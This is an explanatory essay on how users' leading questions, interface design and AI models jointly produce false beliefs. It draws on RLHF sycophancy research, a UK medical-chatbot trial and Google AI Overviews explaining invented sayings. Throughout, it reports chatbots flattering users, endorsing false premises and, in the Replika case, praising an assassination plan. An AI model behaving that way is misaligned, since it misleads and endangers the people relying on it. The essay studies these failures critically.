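# False beliefs produced jointly by users, interfaces and AI models

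## How users, interfaces and models produce a false belief together

People who consult an AI system sometimes form a false belief that the user, the interface and the model produce together. The user asks a question that assumes something false, the interface makes the reply look trustworthy, and the model answers without challenging the assumption. Philosophers, media scholars and computer scientists have each described parts of this process. A co-produced false belief is one that would probably not have formed if the user's input, the interface or the model's behaviour had been different.

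An invented example shows how the user, the interface and the model can each contribute. Mara has left cooked rice on the counter overnight. She asks a chatbot why people fuss about leftover rice, since reheating kills anything that grows in it. The chatbot calls this view sensible. Under the bold heading "Safe to eat", it gives three numbered steps for heating the rice until it steams and a link to a food agency's page on cooking temperatures. Mara eats the rice without opening the link, now sure that reheating makes it safe. She is wrong, because a bacterium common in rice can leave behind a toxin that survives reheating.

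The false text on the screen is distinct from Mara's false belief, and either could have occurred without the other. A cook who knew about the toxin would have thrown the rice away despite reading the same text. Mara could have ended up with a false belief even if every sentence she read had been true, because three accurate steps for reheating rice would have answered her question without correcting its premise. So a model's error rate does not measure how many people end up misinformed.

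Anything that shapes the belief is a contributor. Mara's question contributed a false presupposition, which is something untrue that a question takes for granted. The heading, the numbered steps and the link are interface cues, which are features of presentation that affect trust. The model contributed by agreeing with Mara instead of correcting her. Feedback loops can also contribute. If the first reply leads Mara to ask whether three days would also be fine, a conversation loop has begun. If she presses the thumbs-up button and the developer trains the next model on such approval, her mistake can spread to other users through a training loop.

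### Changing one contributor at a time

We can test whether something contributed by changing it, holding the other contributors fixed, and seeing whether the false belief still forms. If Mara had asked the same chatbot, on the same screen, whether rice is safe after a night on the counter, the reply would probably have warned her. If the model had mentioned the toxin when answering her original question, the tidy layout would have made a correct answer more convincing. If the same words had appeared as plain text with no link, she might have looked further. This example is arranged so that the user's question, the model's answer and the interface all count as contributors.

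Epidemiologists use the same test for disease. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something that was necessary for it when it occurred, with other conditions fixed. An older definition by MacMahon and Pugh, quoted in the primer *Educational note*, is similar in saying that if the cause had been altered, the effect would have changed. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a light switch. People call the switch the cause of the light because it moves last, although the bulb, the wiring and the power supply are just as necessary. A chatbot's reply is like the switch because it comes last and everybody can see it.

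When several contributors pass the test, their shares overlap. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among people who only drink, and 4 among people who only smoke. Without smoking, the first group's rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without drinking, its rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because many of the cases needed both. By the same reasoning, a company cannot rule out its interface as a contributor by showing that users' wording accounts for 75% of the false beliefs, since the interface might account for 75% too. When contributors overlap, blocking any one of them prevents every case that depended on it, even if nobody has identified the others.

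The answer also depends on what the tester varies. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears only in certain strains of fowl, and only when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several strains only yellow corn will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white will blame the diet. Experiments on chatbots carry the same risk. A laboratory will attribute differences in the answers to the model if it puts one leading question to ten models, and to the phrasing if it puts ten phrasings to one model.

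The test misses contributors when either of two was enough alone to produce the false belief. Suppose Mara had also read the same mistake on a recipe forum that morning. Improving the reply alone or removing the forum post alone might then have changed nothing, so both could fail the test even though both pushed her toward the false belief. The test is also hard to apply to single incidents. An experimenter can randomly vary the wording or layout across hundreds of people, but nobody can rerun a real conversation with the same person in the same state of mind. The definition says "probably" to allow for such cases.

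### What the model brings

A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. Language models produce text by predicting likely continuations, and fluent text can be false. Standard grading adds to the problem, according to theoretical work from OpenAI cited in *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Tests that mark each answer right or wrong give no points for "I don't know" and sometimes give a point for a confident guess, so guessing is the better strategy.

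Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer can look identical to a hallucination. Mara's chatbot may have lacked the fact about the toxin, or it may have left the fact out only because her question suggested a different answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates the two by excluding errors that a model makes even when the user has signalled no opinion. Asking the question again without the hint is a small version of the counterfactual test.

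Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train chat models on human approval, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chat model starts out as a program that has learned to continue text. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a second program, the reward model, which gives higher scores to replies that people are more likely to prefer. They then adjust the chat model to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If people tended to pick replies that agreed with them, agreement raises a reply's score, so training can make the chat model agree with users more often even if nobody asked for flattery.

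Shapira and colleagues work out when this training makes replies that endorse a user's false belief more common. In the idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Endorsing replies become more common exactly when their average multiplier is higher than that of correcting replies. When β is small, this happens if endorsing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

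Some made-up numbers show how a slight preference can grow. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55% of the time, which is a gap of about 0.2 points in the usual scoring formula. A model that agreed with false premises half the time before this training would then agree 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. A model that agreed only 1% of the time, because it gave the right answer almost regardless of the user's opinion, would reach only 7% at β = 10. Under this formula, firm prior knowledge therefore limits the rise in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion. In their computational experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused the models' behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered.

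The newest study of whether people prefer agreeable replies finds a weaker preference than is commonly claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries. In all three, the most common outcome was a tie in agreeableness. Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where the user's claim was true and agreeing was therefore correct.

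There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. An AI grader made these judgements, and it matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of a validation set. These findings are compatible with the mathematics, since a slight preference for agreement is enough if training optimises strongly for it. But whether human approval teaches models to flatter depends partly on who does the approving and what the developers ask them to judge.

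Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested models after training, when a product gives them information about the user. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This increase is hard to attribute to any one party, because the user supplied the personal details, a designer decided to put them before the question, and the model responded to them.

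### What the reader does with the answer

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trusting the system less does not achieve this by itself, because a person who disbelieves everything also rejects correct answers. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, makes appropriate reliance harder. For example, lawyers have submitted court filings that cited cases invented by a chatbot. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people mistake fluent language for understanding, so good prose encourages trust even without any layout around it.

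Design can exploit these habits. A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards choices or beliefs that serve the provider and go against the users' interests. Mara's bold heading is probably not a dark pattern, because headings help people read and the provider gained nothing when she ate the rice. But the heading still misled her, so terms that cover only tricks are not enough to describe how designs mislead people.

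### Hallucinating "with" AI

The usual picture of hallucination runs in one direction: the system produces a falsehood and the person receives it. Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, calls this AI hallucinating "at us", and argues that it leaves out what happens when people think with these systems for weeks or months. In those cases, on Osler's account, people can come to hallucinate "with" AI. (Osler uses the word loosely. Most of the examples are false beliefs or delusions, with no false perception in them.)

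The argument rests on distributed cognition, a family of theories according to which thinking can be spread across a person and the tools or people around them. Its best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. When Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook, they argue, the notebook does the job that memory does for others and counts as part of his mind. Osler treats a tool's integration into someone's thinking as a matter of degree, which depends on, among other things, how much information passes back and forth, how easily the person can reach the tool, how far they trust it and how personal it is. A metro map used on a short visit scores low on these measures, while a chatbot that stores past conversations and tailors its replies to them can score very high.

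Osler then describes two routes to a shared delusion. In one, the AI introduces the error. Osler imagines Otto replacing his notebook with a chatbot and asking it to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and Otto sets off to look for a place he now remembers liking. Because Otto uses the chatbot to remember, its mistake becomes part of his remembering.

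On the other route, the person brings the error and the AI builds on it. Osler's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, Chail had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when Chail said he was an assassin, and it called his plan "very wise". Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for storing and working out the plan and a "quasi-Other", something Chail treated as a companion whose agreement counted. People check what is real partly by asking whether others see it too, and Sarai gave Chail that confirmation in replies that started from his own account.

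The counterfactual test gives a less clear result for the Chail case than for the imaginary museum. Clinicians judged that Chail had psychosis, and he might well have believed he was an assassin even without a chatbot. Sarai may have changed how firmly he held the belief and whether he acted on it. Psychiatrists have long observed that people rarely act on their delusions, and Osler suggests only as speculation that the chatbot led Chail to act on his. Documented delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising, provide better evidence than the Chail case when a transcript survives from the beginning.

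A reader can accept most of this without accepting that a chatbot is part of anyone's mind. The counterfactual test works the same way whether a tool is part of a person's thinking or merely influences it, and Osler allows that the lessons about long, two-way exchanges survive if the reader rejects the theory. The most durable of these lessons is that a model can check some claims but not others. It can compare a claim about rice with what it learned in training, but it cannot find out whether a user's mother is hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault (Osler's example), so its reply has to build on what the user has told it. Osler says in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* that these systems lack the experience to know "when they should go along with us and when to push back." Better fact-checking would have saved Mara, but it would do little for the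 user in Osler's example.

### Banal deception, and who answers for it

In *Deceitful Media*, a history of AI, the media scholar Simone Natale (2021) uses the term "banal deception" for the small illusions that make a technology pleasant to use, such as a voice assistant's name and humanlike voice. Such deception is ordinary, useful to the person it deceives, and goes unnoticed as deception. Designers use their knowledge of human psychology to plan for it. Users take an active part, much as a cinema audience lets itself see movement in a series of still pictures. They fill the gaps with their own imagination, so each user perceives a slightly different Alexa. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) extends the idea to ChatGPT, whose word-by-word display invites people to treat it as a speaker, and warns that users' sense of being in control is often illusory.

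Much of this is not, strictly speaking, false belief. People who wish Alexa goodnight know that it does not sleep, and Natale thinks a person can both believe and not believe in a medium at the same time. The concept is better at explaining why interface cues work than how someone comes to believe something false about rice.

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply the idea of banal deception to chatbots. They introduce the word "co-produced" for deception that arises from both a model's training and a user's own projection. Their position paper reports no new experiments. They hope that people who see their own part in the process can withdraw from it, and they propose that auditors follow conversations over time instead of inspecting single screens. They concede that calling users complicit may seem "harsh". It seems harshest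 in their main example, a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

The main objection to the idea of "co-production" is that it can excuse the company that designed the system. Natale writes that responsibility for the outcome of an interaction is "shared between the technology and the human", which leaves out the company, although Natale elsewhere insists on the designers' part. The two sides are also unequal, because a user sees one conversation while a developer can study millions and change the model for everyone. The developer has little reason to discourage the harmful conversations. Osler points out that they build the attachment that keeps people coming back, and Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's further point that making the product less sycophantic could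 reduce engagement and profits.

Whether someone caused something and whether they are answerable for it are separate questions. Rothman and Greenland describe a person who falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The causes include the ice, the wind, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail. Knowing that the shoes were a cause does not settle whether the owner of the path should have put up a rail. The law sometimes singles out one of many causes as "proximate", which requires a further judgement about connection or responsibility. Theories of responsibility differ on how to make that judgement, but a theory can hold the chatbot's developer to account without denying that Mara asked a leading question.

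The reply is logically sound, but it gives less protection in practice because someone has to decide which contributors to vary and which to treat as given. Often the developer decides, since it holds the data. A company that compares its users with one another, but never compares its product with a differently designed one, will keep finding that differences between users explain the false beliefs.

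## A medical trial in which chatbots did better without their users

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether this helps. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or their usual sources. The researchers also gave the same scenarios directly to the chatbots' models, which did far better alone than with users.

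Three doctors drafted ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on what the patient should do. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Others involve gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold. Every scenario contained irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to mention, as real patients do.

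The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use anything they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first asked which healthcare service they needed, with five options from self-care to an ambulance, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The second asked them to name every medical condition relevant to that decision. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition from their combined list,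 with no penalty for wrong guesses. This rule was lenient, although participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The chatbot groups and the control group chose the correct service about equally often, 43% of the time overall, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

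### Where the right answers went missing

When given the whole scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. In conversation with participants it named one in 65.7%, and participants' final answers contained one in fewer than 34.5%. In relative terms, the rate fell by 31% from the first stage to the conversation, then by at least 47% from the conversation to the final answer.

This subtraction treats separate measurements as stages of one process. The 94.7% comes from 600 separate runs in which the researchers directly asked the model for relevant conditions. A participant may have asked only what to do, and the model could have answered without giving a diagnosis even if it had enough information to make one. So part of the 29-point drop may come from what people asked rather than from the symptoms they left out.

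The figure of 31 is a minimum, because the last step also assumes that everyone who named a relevant condition got it from the chatbot. If 5 participants in every 100 recognised the illness without the chatbot mentioning it, then at most 30 used a correct suggestion from the chatbot, and about 36 received one and left it out.

Participants who left out a correct suggestion had little way of telling it from the wrong ones, so they were not necessarily careless. Across the three models, a conversation mentioned 2.21 possible conditions on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

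### What users and models did in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, users opened with only part of the information needed to identify the condition. They added symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mostly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrow the reply much as Mara's question about rice did.

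The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others it focused on a single peripheral term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One conversation contained both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. Some users coped well with such errors. In a conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right conclusion.

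In the best-known pair of transcripts, two users sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the replies. GPT-4o suggested that one user had a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. It told the other to go to the emergency room because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

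Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. The first user didn't mention the sudden onset, and GPT-4o gave reassuring advice without asking how the headache had started. Either a fuller message or one question from the model would probably have changed the outcome, so the user and the model both contributed. The model's share is arguably larger, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already reasons for concern.

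### The models also gave wrong advice on their own

The models often chose wrongly even without users. When given the full scenarios, the three models chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases on average. GPT-4o did best, at 64.7%. Even if its users had described everything perfectly and followed its advice exactly, about 35 in every 100 would have chosen the wrong service. Users actually chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, so the conversation and the final choice accounted for at least another 20 errors in every 100. For Llama 3, which scored 48.8% alone, the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant.

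The control group, who used their usual sources instead of a chatbot, provides another way to apply the counterfactual test. Without the chatbot, about as many people would have chosen the wrong service, but more could have named a relevant condition. So the chatbots seem to have made people's understanding of the illness worse without changing how well they chose what to do about it. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors diagnosed only marginally better with a language model than without one, and worse than the model alone.

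### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often report how well their models do on medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario about that condition correctly.

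An exam question supplies the facts needed, in medical language, and lists the possible answers. The model does not have to find out what the patient has left out, and nobody has to understand or trust its reply. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test built around simulated consultations, attributes most of the models' apparent accuracy to the answer choices.

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient, which is supposed to make the test more realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real users, so a developer could not have used them even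 to identify which scenarios real users would find difficult.

A likely reason is that one model playing the patient ten times produces similar conversations, while real people differ in what they notice, how they describe it and what they already believe. One participant held back a symptom to test the chatbot's diagnosis, and two seem to have treated the model as a person. One comment was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

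Simulated patients are still useful for comparing doctors with models, because both can question the same patient. *MedRoundsQA* compared them on 60 difficult cases. Resident physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 27%. The physicians also needed about 40% fewer turns. The models were worse at reaching a diagnosis by asking questions, a difference that vague patients cannot explain.

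### Whether the findings still hold

The trial's most obvious weakness is the age of its models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger systems. But when GPT-4o's users tried to name a condition, they failed in about 65 cases out of 100, and greater medical knowledge in the model could have prevented only about 5 of those failures. Preventing the rest would require better conversations between users and models, which newer models may or may not produce. Better knowledge and judgement could help more with the choice of service, since GPT-4o by itself chose wrongly in about 35 cases out of 100.

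One of the researchers answers this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* by citing studies that suggest newer systems have the same problems. The studies are relevant, but many test models without users. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* put 60 scenarios written by clinicians to the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, varying details to produce 960 replies. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but sent patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

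In the same test, when the scenario included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, the recommendations in borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. This is evidence that misleading descriptions still influence a newer model's advice. The test cannot show how often people would give such descriptions or follow the advice.

The illnesses in Bean's trial were also imaginary. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without checking a written scenario, and has more reason to keep asking questions than someone earning £2.25. But fear and exhaustion could make real patients do worse than the participants. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the trial's percentages should not be read as error rates for real patients.

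People in the control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with a fairly good alternative. It does not show that a chatbot is worse than nothing for somebody who has no other source of advice.

Trials with real patients have since appeared, but they measure other outcomes. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered it used it. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but gave none with 94.5% of its recommendations for diagnostic tests. The offer lowered the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of having a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

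So chatbot advice influences real decisions, at least when the chatbot repeats the same simple message in most conversations. Users may be much more likely to miss a diagnosis mentioned once among several others. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether patients understood their illness correctly, and they say some of the missing prescriptions may have been appropriate.

Google has also tried a diagnostic chatbot on 98 patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians followed each conversation live. They found no reason to halt any of them under the study's safety rules, but stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group, and patients who use a chatbot at home have no physician watching.

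None of these studies repeats Bean's comparison of a model alone, the same model with users, and people using their ordinary sources, so we do not know whether the gap has narrowed. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (30 November 2026), Flashman still described Bean's trial as the largest user study of chatbots giving medical advice to the public. A closer successor may come from Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed randomised trial that compared laypeople using a language model with laypeople searching the internet.

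### Clarifying questions as a remedy

Flashman, of Patient Safety Learning, wants the public to learn how to use these tools and asks whether the health service should provide the teaching. Lessons could discourage leading questions and very short messages, but they are less likely to help people who do not know which of their symptoms matter. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and can often make a diagnosis from the answers. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

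*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), which cites that study, reports a test of whether newer models ask questions before they give advice. In July 2026 the researchers sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four series of patient messages that began vaguely and became more alarming. One series began with vomiting and a guess at food poisoning, and only later revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies did so.

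The instruction was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions. Only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. The demonstration was small, with one run for each combination of model, case and condition. Still, the same models behaved differently after a few lines of instruction, which suggests that some of the failure comes from how developers set them up.

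People also have to notice the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a set of studies from Google, people discussed their own health concerns with chatbots designed to ask for missing details. All ten participants replied to the chatbot's questions when these came before any answer, but only one participant in ten answered directly when a later version placed them in or after long answers. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

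The researchers responded by moving the chatbot's current answer into a separate column, leaving only its questions in the main conversation. In a randomised comparison with 130 people, users answered these questions far more often than those from an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rated the new chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to them. The two chatbots differed in both model and layout, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The ratings measured satisfaction, and satisfied users may still misunderstand an illness.

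A larger Google trial kept the model and the screen the same and changed only the hidden instructions. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 US adults, most preparing for a real appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used a structured version that first gathered details about them, then explained what to expect and helped them choose questions for the doctor. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the minimal ones. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after the structured version and 57.0% after the minimal one.

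These results are encouraging, but the structured version did several things besides asking questions, and the clinicians reviewed only conversations that users had finished. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the users' ratings. They were looking for at least a moderate correlation, so there could still be a weak one. Even so, developers should not assume that users who feel well prepared have received good information.

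Clarifying questions may even make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. The researchers planted a mistake in two of each person's three recommendations, such as a two-week delivery time when the user needed the item within one week. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged. The others spent an average of 81 seconds and accepted 39%.

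They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. The questions therefore made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice, even though the two groups reported similar trust in the assistant. Whether the questions help overall depends on how much they improve the advice. Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and that asking questions first reduces this to 30%. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, people would still accept about 16 wrong answers in every 100, the same as before. The questions would have to remove more than a quarter of the errors to reduce the number of wrong answers people accept.

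Patients may check advice about chest pain more carefully than advice about a hotel, so these rates may not carry over to medicine. In the experiment, people accepted 60% of the mistaken recommendations when the mistake concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. If patients show the same pattern, they will be less likely to notice that a chatbot has misjudged a symptom if it asked them about that symptom first.

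## Search questions with false premises and the answers shown above the results

For many searches, Google now places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, at or near the top of the results page, usually without asking the user anything first. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 2 billion people see these summaries each month. Overviews appear in ordinary searches whether or not users want them, whereas people who open a chatbot have chosen to consult an AI system.

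*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google retrieves web pages, uses a version of its Gemini model to summarize them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. A false premise in the user's question can go uncorrected throughout this process. The user's wording influences which pages Google retrieves, so a question with a false premise tends to bring up pages that contain the same premise. The model then answers the question as worded, and Google displays the answer above the results, where people look first.

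The wording also affects whether an Overview appears. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 73.4% for "why", compared with 55.5% for "is" and 39.8% for "did". "Why" questions usually assume something is true, while "did" questions often ask whether it is. "Can" questions were an exception, as 34 of 35 also produced an Overview.

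### The invented sayings of April 2025

In April 2025, people noticed that they could make up a saying, type it into Google with the word "meaning", and get an explanation. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice". *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* (Tangermann) quotes the Overview as saying that it "means you can't trick or deceive someone a second time" after tricking them once. An Overview also explained "a loose dog won't surf" as a playful way of saying that something is unlikely. *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) quotes WIRED's Brian Barrett, who found that Overviews also gave origins for such sayings.

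The word "meaning" in the query falsely implies that the saying already exists. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that Gemini made the same mistake by treating the words as an established phrase. Since probably nobody had used the phrase before, Gemini had little to summarise except the user's own words.

Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, defends some of the explanations. The one for "You can't lick a badger twice" is a reasonable reading, because "lick" can mean "defeat". A person hearing the phrase for the first time might guess the same meaning, but most people would say that they were guessing.

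Many of the people who shared these answers had invented the sayings themselves, so the answers did not fool them. But a language learner who came across one of the sayings in a joke and looked it up might well come to believe that English speakers use it.

Such answers are hard to reconcile with Google's public statements, quoted by Xu and colleagues. Google says it shows Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds them back on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. It also says that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from retrieved pages. That argument is weakest for unusual queries, which may have no relevant pages to retrieve. Google warns under each Overview that AI responses may include mistakes, but a German court still held it liable for false Overviews in June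 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Asking the same question neutrally

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much a question's wording matters. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and put each to several models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. A response counted as correct if it rejected a false claim or agreed with a true one. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on:

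| How the user raises the claim | False claims handled correctly | True claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it is true | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Mentions having heard it and asks for more | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Requests an article confirming it | 70.3% | 88.9% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 91.4% |

As the wording became more insistent, the model agreed more often whether or not the claim was true, so it rejected fewer false claims and accepted more true ones. The steepest fall came with the demand for a report, which few people would type into a search box. The 7.6-point drop between the neutral question and the request for evidence is probably a better guide for search. Sathyanathan and colleagues also tested models directly, without Google's retrieval step, and a language model wrote most of the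 questions.

Across all five wordings, the reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Missing knowledge explains only part of this. *Knowing but Not Correcting*, a May 2026 paper, reports that routine task requests make models less likely to correct a false premise even when they have the knowledge to recognize it. One of its test prompts is a request to summarize the educational philosophy of Elon Musk, who is falsely described as Stanford University's president.

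Models differ widely in how often they object to a false premise. BullshitBench, a 2026 test by Peter Gostev that Arena describes, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the premise in 91% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 48%, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37%, and the lowest-scoring models in 2%. Extended reasoning often made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that graded the answers, which may have raised its score, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers can train models to object.

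Small models that run on the user's device may need that training most. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one that a company had already released. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Comparable models invented answers far less often, so its size alone does not explain the result.

### How beliefs shape searches

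The researchers wrote the leading questions in these tests. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied where such questions come from in ordinary life. They attribute them to what they call the narrow search effect, in which people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe and search engines return results that match those terms. They tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

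In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned towards one side. The slant tended to match the person's own view, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had wanted to confirm their belief, so most of the slant was apparently unintentional.

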